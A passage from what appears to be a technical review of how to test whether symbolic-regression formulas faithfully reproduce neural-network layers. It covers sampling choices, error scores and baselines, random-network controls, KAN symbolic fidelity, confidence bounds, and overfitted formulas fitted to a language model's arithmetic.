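With two classes, d equals 2|p₁ − 0.5|, so it is smallest where the network's prediction is least certain. With more classes, d is zero only if all of them tie, and it can rank points wrongly. For example, in a network with four classes, a point with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) lies on the boundary between the first two classes, but its d is 1.0. A point with probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has a d of only 0.3, even though the first class is twice as probable as any other. The procedure would therefore keep the second point ahead of the first. The gap between the two highest probabilities would be a better measure, as it is 0 for the first point and 0.2 for the second.

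SRNet did badly on one of the five datasets, which describes mushrooms by 22 features. Its test accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 93.8% for LIME and 98.2% for MAPLE, another method that fits linear models locally. The flaw in d cannot be the cause, because this dataset has two classes. Luo and colleagues blame the number of features, since 1,000 points are very sparse in 22 dimensions. They are right about the sparsity. Cutting each feature's range in half divides the box into about 4.2 million cells, and 1,000 points can reach at most 0.024% of them.

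But sparsity can hardly be the whole explanation, because LIME and MAPLE worked from the same boundary samples. SRNet's formula for the mushrooms is a linear function of four features, which gives one flat boundary for the whole dataset, while the other two methods can fit a different linear model to each case. A single flat boundary may have been too crude. The sampled points are also a problem, because features such as gill colour are categories stored as code numbers, and a random draw within their range can produce a code between two colours or a combination of features that no mushroom has.

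Boundary sampling also changes what an average error measures. For the "adult" dataset, the reported errors come from the 1,000 boundary points, not the 48,842 records. They describe cases where the network is least certain, so the match on a typical record could be better or worse.

### When familiar inputs give way to new ones

A check on familiar inputs can't show whether the match will hold on different ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the models' attention, the component that decides which earlier symbols to use at each position. One simplification kept only the main directions of variation, computed from 1,000 training sequences.

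With only four dimensions left, the simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often predicted something different. Anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to fail on those patterns.

Friedman and colleagues also simplified the model by making it attend only to the symbol with the highest score. This version matched the original even on unfamiliar patterns. It differed only on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better. Matching the original on one kind of new input therefore did not guarantee matching it on another.

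They found similar gaps in somewhat larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. In the worst case, simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also helps predict the next bracket.

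Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the directions came from familiar data, so adding unfamiliar data might help. Second, a feature can be essential on new inputs even if it accounts for little of the variation in the activations. A method that keeps only the directions with the most variation may discard such a feature even if the data include it. These experiments used small models, and the stand-ins were reduced copies of a component, not formulas. The result is still relevant to symbolic surrogates, most directly when the search works on a few principal components, as in Tan and colleagues' language-model experiments.

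SRNet's formulas also seem to match the network less closely outside the range used for fitting. When Luo and colleagues tested wider domains, LIME stayed closer to the network than SRNet did. The comparison somewhat favors LIME, because LIME fits new local models in the outer region, while SRNet has to extrapolate a formula fitted to the inner one.

Some surrogates still match the network on altered inputs. Belrose and Rigg took the linear approximation of their MNIST network, found the ten directions it uses in the 784-dimensional space of images, and removed them from the images one after another. The network's accuracy fell almost in step with that of its approximations. It was below 50% after four directions and close to chance after ten, although people could still read the digits. Removing all ten directions guaranteed that the linear approximation would fail, but not that the network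 would. The test is narrower than Friedman and colleagues' tests, however, because the approximation determined how the images changed. It shows that the network depends on the same directions, but not how well the two would agree on other inputs, such as digits in an unfamiliar handwriting.

### Isolated and chained comparison

In an isolated comparison, the formula for a later layer receives the network's own activations from the previous layer. In a chained comparison, it receives the output of the previous layer's surrogate, including any error.

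Suppose the sigmoid unit h = s(x) feeds a second unit that computes s(8h − 6). The surrogate for the first unit is 0.5 + 0.25x, as before. The surrogate for the second is 2h − 1, the tangent line to the second unit's output at h = 0.75.

| x | First unit | First surrogate | Second unit | Second surrogate, isolated | Second surrogate, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
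| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.625 | 0.265 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.762 | 1.000 |

At x = 1, the second formula is almost exact when given the network's own activation. In the chain, it receives 0.750 instead of the network's 0.731, and its slope of 2 doubles that error of 0.019 to 0.038. At x = 2, its error is 0.022 in isolation and 0.260 in the chain, where the first formula passes it 1.000, a value that a sigmoid unit can never produce. A chain can therefore shift a later formula's inputs even when the network's own inputs are familiar.

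The chained error is the formula's own error on the network's activations plus the change that the earlier surrogate's error causes in the formula's output. These two terms can have opposite signs. At x = 0.5, the second formula alone is 0.020 too low, but the first surrogate's error raises its output by 0.005, so the chain is only 0.015 too low.

The isolated comparison tests whether a formula describes its own layer. The chained comparison tests whether the formulas together reproduce the network up to that layer, so anyone who wants to combine them into one formula for the whole network needs the chained result. Replacing one layer with its formula and leaving the rest of the network unchanged is different from both comparisons.

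How a formula was fitted affects which comparison it is likely to pass. Tan and colleagues fit each block to its own recorded inputs and outputs, which favours the isolated comparison. They note that the effect of replacing several layers of a language model is not simply the sum of the individual effects. *NN2Poly* (2021) builds a chain of polynomials through a trained network. For each unit, it derives one polynomial for the weighted sum and another that approximates the unit's activation function applied to that sum. Errors in early layers therefore carry through to the output polynomials.

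SRNet also works along a chain, but it fits each formula using the previous surrogate's output as input, so a later formula can correct earlier errors. In the example above, the first surrogate's error is completely predictable, and the formula s(8·s(4h − 2) − 6) would undo it, matching the second unit exactly for every x. But if the formula receives the network's own activation at x = 2, it gives 0.638 where the unit gives 0.740. It therefore describes the second layer poorly, even though it is part of a perfect surrogate for the two layers together. The errors that Luo and colleagues report for each layer come from this kind of fit, so a low error does not show that the formula would match the layer if it received the layer's real inputs.

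## Scoring the match

Running the chosen inputs through the layer and the formula produces two tables of numbers, each with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Most published checks reduce the comparison between them to a single score. The choice of score matters because the same formula can beat a trivial replacement on one score and lose to it on another.

### Scores for a single unit

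For one unit, let aᵢ be its activation on input i, gᵢ the formula's value for the same input, and n the number of inputs. The usual scores are:

- mean squared error = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − gᵢ)²
- R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the unit's activations)
- maximum error = the largest value of |aᵢ − gᵢ|
- share over tolerance = the fraction of inputs for which |aᵢ − gᵢ| exceeds a chosen limit

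The mean squared error squares each gap between the formula's output and the unit's activation, so one gap of 0.5 adds as much as a hundred gaps of 0.05. R² compares this error with how much the unit's activation varies. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the unit's average, and negative for a worse one, with no lower limit.

The table gives all four scores for the sigmoid unit, with inputs spread evenly between −4 and 4.

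| Replacement for s(x) | Mean squared error | R² | Maximum error | Inputs off by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0.5 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.482 | 90% |
| 0.5 + 0.25x | 0.054 | 0.58 | 0.518 | 53% |
| 0.5 + 0.153x | 0.0043 | 0.97 | 0.131 | 6% |

The line 0.5 + 0.25x has less than half the mean squared error of the constant. Its maximum error is slightly larger, because the line keeps rising after the sigmoid has levelled off. Either of the first two scores can support a claim that the formula is close on average, but a claim that it is close everywhere requires the maximum error. The share over tolerance is the easiest score to explain, but it depends on the tolerance chosen, which should be based on how large a gap the rest of the network can absorb.

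R² can be misleadingly low for a unit whose activation barely varies. If a unit's activations have a standard deviation of 0.0005, a formula that is always 0.001 too high has an R² of −3. That formula is accurate enough for most purposes, so it makes sense to report the raw error next to R².

### One failed unit among four

A layer usually has many units, and people often pool them into a single score. Suppose a layer has four units, and the formulas for them do as follows:

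| Unit | Variance | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.0008 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.0008 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.0008 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.0020 | 0.00 |
| Pooled | 0.0605 | 0.0011 | 0.98 |

The formula for unit 4 predicts no better than a constant, but the pooled R² is still 0.98 because unit 4 contributes less than 1% of the layer's total variance. The failure could still matter a great deal. If the next layer gives unit 4 a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, unit 4 affects the next layer's weighted sum more than any other unit does. Averaging the four R² values gives 0.74, which is low enough to suggest a problem, but in a layer of 100 units with one such failure the average would again be 0.98. It is safest to report R² for every unit, or for the worst few if there are too many to list.

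Some people pool in a worse way, by putting all the activations into one list and measuring the variance around a single mean. Differences between the units' means then count as variance that the formula has explained. If three units have means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, each with a variance of 0.005, a surrogate that always returns those means gets a pooled R² of 0.96, even though it ignores its input. It would also look convincing in a side-by-side heat map, because each column would be about the right colour.

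### What an error is worth

A raw error is hard to interpret without the error of a trivial replacement for comparison. Luo and colleagues took errors below 0.1 as a sign that SRNet's formulas represent the hidden layers. If a sigmoid unit's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the constant 0.5 passes this test, because its error equals the variance of the activations, which is 1/12, or 0.083. The line 0.5 + 0.25x also passes on inputs between −4 and 4, with an error of 0.054, even though more than half of its values are off by over 0.1.

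Activations between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, reached when half are 0 and half are 1. This puts an upper limit on R² even when the variance is unreported. For the first hidden layer of K1, the network trained on 2 sin(x)cos(y), the error is 0.0534, so the pooled R² is at most 1 − 0.0534/0.25, or 0.79. If the activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pooled R² is 0.36.

Small errors in later layers can be equally uninformative. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first unit computes h = s(x), and the second computes s(h). The second unit's output ranges only from 0.57 to 0.68, with a variance of about 0.0010. A constant equal to that unit's mean would therefore have a lower error than the 0.00139 that SRNet's formula has in the second hidden layer of K1. The K1 units may well vary much more than this, but the error alone does not show whether they do.

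Anyone who reports an error for a surrogate should report these beside it, computed on the same inputs:

- The error of a constant, set to each unit's average. R² already includes this comparison if the variance is each unit's own.
- The error of a linear fit to the layer's inputs. On inputs between −4 and 4, a straight line has an R² of 0.97 against the sigmoid, so a formula full of sines and exponentials that also scores 0.97 has found nothing that a line would miss.
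- The score that the same search achieves on a network with random weights.

Deleting the layer altogether is a further baseline for tests that put the formula in the layer's place.

### The same search on a random network

The random-network baseline, the least common of these, runs the whole method on a network that cannot contain what researchers are looking for, to see whether the method still finds it. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks needs this kind of control. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

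The test keeps the network's design and its inputs but draws new random weights. The researcher applies the method to B such networks, scores each result as for the trained network, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of the 20 match or beat the trained network, p is 4/21, or 0.19.

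Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, which are simple models that people train to read some property off a network's activations. In one experiment, the probes used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word at the start, and it survives a pass through random layers.

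In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The initial embeddings of the place names already gave an R² of about 0.45, and the R² was still about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did better by a statistically clear margin, but most of their score was already available from the embeddings, so comparing them only with guessing would overstate their contribution.

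None of these experiments involved symbolic formulas, but the problem is likely to be at least as bad for them because random layers are often easy to fit. Networks usually start training with small random weights. A sigmoid unit with small weights stays near the middle of its curve, where it is almost a straight line, so a search would find a short formula with an R² close to 1 for most units of an untrained network.

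Suppose a trained layer has an R² of 0.98 and the random layers average 0.999. The formula for the trained layer is still accurate, but the comparison undermines the claim that training has given the layer some simple structure. The improvement over a linear fit might be a better score for testing that claim. If a line reaches 0.60 on the trained unit and the formula reaches 0.98, the search has found a curve that training put there. On a random unit where a line already reaches 0.999, a formula can improve the score by at most 0.001.

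A researcher can also randomise only the layer in question and keep the rest of the trained network, to see whether the match depends on that layer's weights or on its inputs. Méloux and colleagues point out that different random controls test different things, so researchers should report which one they used. They also say that such controls often take little compute, but that is less true here because each random network needs its own full search.

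### Free scale and offset

After choosing the formula f, SRNet fits a scale w and an offset b for each unit. With a least-squares fit of this kind, R² equals the squared correlation between f and the unit's activations. The score therefore depends only on how closely the two are linearly related, and a wrong offset, scale or sign in f does not lower it.

In the running example, the proposed formula, 0.5 + 0.25x, has an R² of 0.58 on the wide range. Fitting w and b changes the formula to 0.5 + 0.153x and raises R² to 0.97. Both scores are correct, but the second belongs to a different surrogate.

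The fitted constants are legitimate if they are part of the published surrogate and stay fixed when somebody tests it on new inputs. They are also harmless if the claim is only about the shape of the response. *Class Symbolic Regression* (2023), for example, looks for one formula that fits several datasets with different constants, so it reports R² after refitting all the constants on new test data. That is a sensible score for the shared form, but it doesn't measure how well one set of constants would predict the new data.

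Allowing a free scale and offset when scoring a match is misleading if the constants are the important part of the formula. For example, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is F = 1.8C + 32. The formula "C" would match it perfectly, even though it lacks the two constants needed for the conversion.

Free constants also make a surrogate look shorter than it is. For instance, SRNet's one-term formula for the second hidden layer of the "adult" network has 200 additional constants, two for each of the layer's 100 units. Refitting the constants on the few inputs shown in a heat map also makes the match partly automatic. With two inputs, any formula that gives two different values will match every unit exactly. With nine, a formula unrelated to the unit would still have an average R² of about 0.125, assuming normally distributed values.

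### The symbolic fidelity of a network

The scores so far are for one formula. Bagrow and Bongard have a score for a whole network, which they call symbolic fidelity. It applies to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, the networks with a learned curve on each connection. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they define it as

symbolic fidelity = (active connections whose curve a short formula matches) / (all active connections)

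A match must meet their earlier condition of an R² of at least 1 − ε² on the values that reach the connection. Besides ε = 0.1, they use ε = 0.01, which requires an R² of at least 0.9999. A short formula is a sum of at most one, two or three terms, each a basic function with free constants for scale and shift both inside and outside the function. Despite its name, the result describes how easily the parts of a network can be written as formulas, not the fidelity of a surrogate.

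A connection counts as active if the variance of its output is more than 1% of the variance of the sum it feeds into and more than a hundred-millionth of the variance of the network's output. Without this filter, many connections that do almost nothing could raise a network's score, because a constant is a very short formula. All active connections count equally, whether they supply 2% or 90% of the variance of a sum.

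If no connection is active, the score is 100% by convention. This happened in one of Bagrow and Bongard's tests, where the target was 2 sin(x)cos(y) with both variables between −π and π. The network had no hidden layer, so it could only add a curve in x to a curve in y. On this range the best such sum is a constant, because sin(x) and cos(y) both average zero. In all ten training runs, the version of the network that could switch off its connections did so, and it scored 100% despite having learned nothing about the target. Bagrow and Bongard flag this case and also give their totals without it.

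The score also depends on the list of basic functions. For this group of tests, the list was x, x² and sine. When the target was √x, an ordinary KAN with a single connection reproduced it with an R² that rounds to 1.0000. It still scored 0% at the strict tolerance, even with three terms allowed, because the square root was not on the list.

The paper's opening example shows why such a score is useful. Two networks, one of them an ordinary KAN, learned sin(x)/x for x between 1 and 15, each multiplying the outputs of its two connections. Both were accurate, but the ordinary KAN scored 0% and the other scored 100%. The product doesn't determine the two curves, because c(x)sin(x) and 1/(x·c(x)) multiply to sin(x)/x for any function c(x) that is never zero. The ordinary KAN learned two curves that no single term on the list could match.

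The second network was an S2KAN, the type Bagrow and Bongard propose. During training, each connection of an S2KAN can select from ready-made functions or use a flexible curve, and a penalty encourages it to switch off whatever it does not need. In this example, the ready-made functions included the right ones, sin(x) and 1/x. When Bagrow and Bongard removed 1/x, the flexible curve learned it almost exactly in three of five runs, which an ordinary KAN never did.

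They also compared the two types on four real datasets. The table gives medians over 30 training runs. "Strict" allows two terms with ε = 0.01, and "loose" allows three terms with ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Test R², KAN | Test R², S2KAN | Strict, KAN | Strict, S2KAN | Loose, KAN | Loose, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 91.3% |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 2.6% | 85.4% | 83.2% | 94.4% |
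| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 0.0% | 64.3% | 74.5% | 92.9% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.0% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 65.9% |

S2KAN scores higher throughout, with little difference in accuracy. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that part of this advantage arises because the functions available to S2KAN in training overlap with the list used for scoring. On the concrete dataset, the same ordinary KANs score 2.6% or 83.2% depending on the tolerance and the number of terms, so a symbolic fidelity score is close to meaningless without its settings.

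S2KAN had the higher median score in 114 of 180 comparisons across ten standard test formulas, three network designs and six settings, and tied in the other 66. However, it was less accurate. The ordinary KAN's typical error was at most 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 23 for S2KAN. Both missed that mark on 2 sin(x)cos(y) with no hidden layer. A network can be easy to write down as a formula without being accurate, and vice versa. In the worst of the six cases where only S2KAN missed the mark, the target was sin(x²)cos(x) − 1. S2KAN had a median R² of 0.80 and a symbolic fidelity of 100% at the strict setting, while the ordinary KAN had an R² of 1.0000 and a symbolic fidelity of 12.5%.

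### Near-perfect scores and wrong formulas

A formula with an R² of 0.999 is not necessarily the right one. Research on symbolic regression offers some evidence of this, because researchers there often test programs on data from a known formula. The best-known collection of tests is SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025).

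*ParFam* (2023) explains that researchers report two rates for problems with a known formula. The symbolic solution rate is the share of problems on which the program finds the true formula. The accuracy solution rate is the share on which its formula has an R² above 0.999. Separate rates are useful because a formula can be accurate without being the true one. On inputs between −1 and 1, for example, the straight line 0.5 + 0.238x has an R² of 0.9996 against the sigmoid.

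Rates of exact recovery vary widely. *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024) reports 63.25% on SRBench, up from 52.65% for the best earlier method. On the newer *ERBench* (2026), PySR found about 30% of the formulas and the other five programs almost none. PySR was nearly perfect on formulas with one to three operations and did worse as they got longer. The formulas people most want to extract from a hidden layer are probably long.

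The clearest evidence on near-perfect scores comes from SRBench's successor, *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025). *Call for Action* tested 25 methods on 24 datasets, 12 of them from physics and related sciences. For each of the 12, it printed the formula that came closest to the accepted one in size and accuracy. Seven of these formulas have an R² that rounds to 1.00. At least two of the seven datasets have no known true formula. The others include datasets for Kepler's law of planetary motion, Planck's law of radiation and the Rydberg formula for spectral lines, but no method found any of these laws. The only first-principles law that any method recovered was Leavitt's, which relates the brightness of certain stars to how fast they pulsate, and the R² for that dataset was 0.97.

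Kepler's law shows how far wrong an excellent fit can be. The law says that a planet's period grows as the distance from the sun to the power 1.5. From six data points, the search produced

1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

where a is the distance, and both distance and period are in standardised units. A hyperbolic tangent levels off, so this formula has a longest possible period. If the standardisation covered all six planets known to Kepler, that limit is under 40 years. Uranus, which nobody had discovered yet, takes 84.

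These datasets have only 6 to 236 rows, and many are noisy. Noise keeps even the true law below an R² of 1, and Aldeia and colleagues note that a longer formula with a higher R² is often fitting the noise. A hidden layer has neither problem, because its activations contain no measurement noise and one can record as many as one likes. Any gap between the layer and the formula is therefore a real difference, and more inputs can expose a formula like the one for Kepler's law. But in either setting, a high R² alone does not identify the formula.

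*MOSAIC-SR* (2026) keeps invalid formulas and searches that ran out of time in the total and counts them as failures. A report on a hidden layer should do the same with units that have no usable formula. If the search found usable formulas for 60 of 100 units, an average R² over those 60 covers only part of the layer.

### Drawing a readable heat map

A heat map of the difference, the formula's value minus the unit's, is a good way to see where a formula fails. White can mark zero, with one colour for too high and another for too low. This is better than two activation maps side by side, which readers have to subtract by eye. The sign matters because a formula that is always too high needs a new constant, while one that is too high for some inputs and too low for others probably has the wrong slope or shape.

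All the maps in a figure should share one colour scale. If each map's scale runs from its own lowest value to its own highest, activations of [0.6, 0.6, 0.3] and [0.9, 0.9, 0.3] get identical colours. If some units vary far less than others, dividing each unit's differences by that unit's standard deviation keeps a failure like unit 4's visible.

The rows should run from the largest error to the smallest, and the caption should explain how the inputs were chosen. With 1,000 inputs and space for nine, one could show the worst three, three from the middle and the best three. Next to the formula's map there should be one for a baseline, on the same inputs and the same scale. For the sigmoid unit and five inputs, the numbers behind the two maps would be:

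| x | 0.5 + 0.25x minus s(x) | Constant 0.5 minus s(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.518 | −0.482 |
| −4 | −0.518 | +0.482 |
| −2 | −0.119 | +0.381 |
| 1 | +0.019 | −0.231 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The line is too high for positive x and too low for negative x, so its slope is too steep for this range. The constant errs in the opposite direction, and it is closer to the unit than the line is at both ends.

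## How much a sample of inputs can prove

A formula that stays within tolerance on every input in a sample may still fail on other inputs. If the sample is random, its size limits how common such failures can be.

### A run without failures

Call an input bad if the gap between the layer and the formula exceeds the tolerance there, and let p be the share of bad inputs in the distribution. One random draw avoids the bad inputs with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share that a clean run leaves plausible:

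p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence

| Inputs tried, none of them bad | Share of bad inputs is at most |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger samples, 3/n is close enough. The 95% is how often the method works, not the chance that a particular formula is good. If more than 1% of inputs are bad, fewer than one in 20 samples of 299 inputs will contain no bad ones.

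In the sigmoid example, if x is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the tolerance is 0.1, the line 0.5 + 0.25x fails only when x is below −1.86 or above 1.86, which is about 7% of the range. Nine random inputs include no failures 53% of the time. It takes 42 inputs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

One bad input among 59 raises the upper limit on the share of bad inputs from 5% to 7.8%, and getting back to 5% takes a sample of 93 with only one failure. In SRNet's heat map for the second hidden layer of K1, the formula was off by 0.3 on two units for the first of nine inputs. Even if it matched the network on the other eight, up to 43% of inputs could have gaps that large.

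A clean run therefore supports a claim with two numbers in it, a tolerance and a share of exceptions. In a 2020 paper on copying neural networks from their answers, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov gave such claims a name. Two functions f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for x drawn from S,

Prob[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Between −2 and 2, the line and the sigmoid are (0.1, 0.07)-functionally equivalent. They are also (0.12, 0)-functionally equivalent, because the gap never exceeds 0.12 on that range.

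### A bound on the average gap

Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee for an average. If no gap can be larger than B, then with 95% confidence

true average ≤ sample average + B · √(ln 20 / 2n)

Between −2 and 2, the unit and the line both stay between 0 and 1, so the gap between them can't exceed 1 and B = 1 is safe. Suppose 1,000 random inputs give an average gap of 0.033, which is also the true average. The margin is √(2.996/2000) = 0.039, so the upper bound on the true average is 0.072. With nine inputs the margin would be 0.41, too large to be useful here. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000 inputs.

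The bound is this loose because it has to cover the case where nearly all gaps are 0 and a few are as large as B. B also has to be an upper limit justified in advance, so the largest gap in the sample can't be used. If the formula contains a reciprocal, the gap may have no upper limit.

Both guarantees hold only for the distribution the sample was drawn from. If a line doesn't fail on any of 299 inputs drawn between −1 and 1, it fails on at most 1% of inputs in that range, but the same line fails on 53% of inputs between −4 and 4. The draws must also be independent. For their language-model experiments, Tan and colleagues took each set of 178,000 tokens from a single chunk of text. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a context, so each set provides much less evidence than 178,000 independent inputs would.

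### When the formula should be exact

A sample can support much stronger conclusions if the claim is that the formula equals the layer exactly. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and the logistic function are analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions. Two different analytic functions on the same interval can agree only on a set of measure zero, so a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing where they agree. The line and the sigmoid, for example, agree only at x = 0.

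In exact arithmetic, one random input would therefore be enough to tell whether the two functions are equal. Different values there would prove that they differ, and equal values would show, with probability 1, that they are equal everywhere. For example, one such input could confirm that 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(x/2) is the sigmoid.

Computers round numbers, usually to about 16 digits, so a difference smaller than the rounding error would go undetected. The argument also fails for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). That function is not analytic at 0, and it agrees with the formula "x" for every positive input.

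For polynomials there is a version that avoids rounding, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Suppose two different polynomials have a difference of total degree d, and someone picks each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set of N values. The lemma gives

Prob[the polynomials agree at the chosen point] ≤ d/N

For polynomials of degree 10 and whole-number inputs from 1 to 1,000, the chance of an accidental agreement is at most 1% at one point and at most one in a million at three independent points. These bounds don't depend on the number of variables.

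None of this helps with an approximate surrogate, because the theorem concerns exact agreement and does not limit how often two functions can be close. The first random draw would show that the line is not the sigmoid, which is already known. The two are equal at only one point between −2 and 2, but they are within 0.1 of each other on 93% of that range.

Closeness at many random points also does not guarantee closeness across the rest of the range. The function s(x) + e^(−(1000(x−1))²) is analytic, and it follows the sigmoid except for a narrow spike of height 1 at x = 1. Only 0.08% of inputs between −2 and 2 fall where the spike is higher than 0.1, so a random sample of 299 would miss that region about 80% of the time.

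### Choosing the formula on the test sample

The bounds so far assume that someone chose the formula before drawing the sample. Suppose instead that someone tests ten candidate formulas on the same nine inputs and keeps any that pass. If each formula is wrong on 7% of the range and these stretches don't overlap, each input can rule out at most one formula, so at least one wrong formula will pass.

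With M candidates, the chance that some formula with more than a share p of bad inputs passes is at most M(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the corrected bound:

p ≤ 1 − (0.05/M)^(1/n)

With 20 candidates, 299 clean inputs give a limit of 2% instead of 1%, and a 1% limit takes 597 inputs. The number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of candidates, so even a billion candidates would need only 2,361 inputs for the same 1% limit.

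Counting the candidates is hard if the search used the same sample. M then has to cover every formula the search could have returned, including those it discarded and every value it might have given their constants. A fresh sample is much simpler, because M is 1 again if only the chosen formula is tested on it.

### Fifty additions by a language model

The formulas that Tan and colleagues fitted to the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct illustrate these ideas well, especially the one for addition, where a formula with strange extra terms was selected over x₀ + x₁. The code and printed results are in *LLM Learned Operations*, a notebook in SymTorch's documentation.

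The notebook's program draws 50 random pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 998. It puts each pair into a short question, lets the model write its most probable answer, and extracts the final number from the text. The search then fits formulas to the 50 answers, using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials. These are some of the candidates:

| Nodes | Formula | Mean squared error |
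|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1002.9 | 152,241 |
| 3 | x₀ + x₁ | 8,858 |
| 8 | x₀ + x₁ + 1/(x₀ − 69.006) | 5,540 |
| 10 | x₀ + x₁·(0.978 + 1/(x₀ − 70.186)) | 1,634 |
| 22 | the selected formula | 1,009 |

The selected formula, with rounded constants, is

x₀ + x₁·[1.071 + 1/(x₀ − 70.165) − 0.000129·(x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.800))]

Before comparing scores, PySR's default rule discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the Pareto front. The lowest error here was 705, so the cut-off was 1,057. The rule therefore discarded x₀ + x₁, which would otherwise have won on PySR's score for error removed per added node, with 1.42 against 0.11.

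Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors, and the model does make errors. In one of the notebook's examples, it gives 1,445 for 972 + 373, which is 100 too high and looks like a carrying mistake. If the model made such mistakes consistently, they would be systematic, but a search limited to these operations could hardly express them.

The alternative is overfitting, and the notebook includes a warning that its longer formulas may overfit. The printed errors strongly suggest that this happened. In the eight-node formula, the extra term equals −159 when x₀ is 69, and its size is about 1 or less at every other whole number. Yet it lowers the mean squared error by 3,318. That is almost exactly the drop expected if the sample contained one pair with x₀ = 69 and the model's answer to it was 600 too low.

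A miss of 600 adds 360,000 to the total squared error, or 7,200 to the average over 50 pairs. A single answer therefore seems to account for about 81% of the 8,858 average squared error of x₀ + x₁. Subtracting its contribution leaves 1,658, almost the same as the error of 1,657 for a ten-node formula with a similar spike near 69, which another search in the notebook found on the same pairs.

The selected formula has its own spike near 70 and gives absurd values between the sampled points. For 70 + 500, it gives about −2,460. The model seems very unlikely to give an answer like that.

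Multiplication shows the same pattern. The plain product has a mean squared error of 16.8 billion on the 50 pairs, and the selected formula has 3.9 million. One miss of about 915,000 would explain practically the whole difference. The selected formula is

x₁·[x₀ + 1/(1.656 − 31.26 sin x₀)]

The sine of a whole number of radians varies almost like a random number, so a reciprocal of this kind can have a large effect at a few whole numbers and almost none at the rest. At x₀ = 933, the extra term is about −933 and cancels almost the entire product. The published formula for converting temperatures also contains reciprocals, which spike near 52, 130 and 169 degrees.

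Testing the model on new pairs could settle which reading is right. If the extra terms describe consistent errors, the selected formula should also beat x₀ + x₁ on a few hundred new pairs. A more specific test would add many different numbers to each of 68, 69, 70 and 71. Repeated errors with 69 would suggest a general problem with that number rather than an isolated mistake. One could also repeat the search on several new sets of 50 pairs. A term that reflects a real bias should reappear each time, while a spike that fits one wrong answer would move as the wrong answers change between sets.

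### Searching for the worst input

Random draws are an inefficient way to find rare failures, but the program can also search for them by gradient ascent. It starts at a random input, calculates the direction in which the squared gap between the layer and the formula grows fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step leaves the region of interest, the program moves the input back to the edge. It repeats this until the gap stops growing, then tries again from other starting points and keeps the largest gap found.

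For the line and the sigmoid between −2 and 2, the search climbs to one of the ends and finds the largest gap, 0.119, from every starting point except exactly 0. There the slope of the squared gap is zero, so the search never moves. It would fail more often with the spike at x = 1, because the spike doesn't affect the slope until the input is very close to it.

The largest gap a search finds between the formula and the layer is a lower bound on the worst gap. A large gap refutes the claim that the formula is close everywhere, but a small one may only mean that the search missed larger gaps. For a hidden layer, it is best to search over the network's own inputs, so that any failure the search finds can occur in the network.

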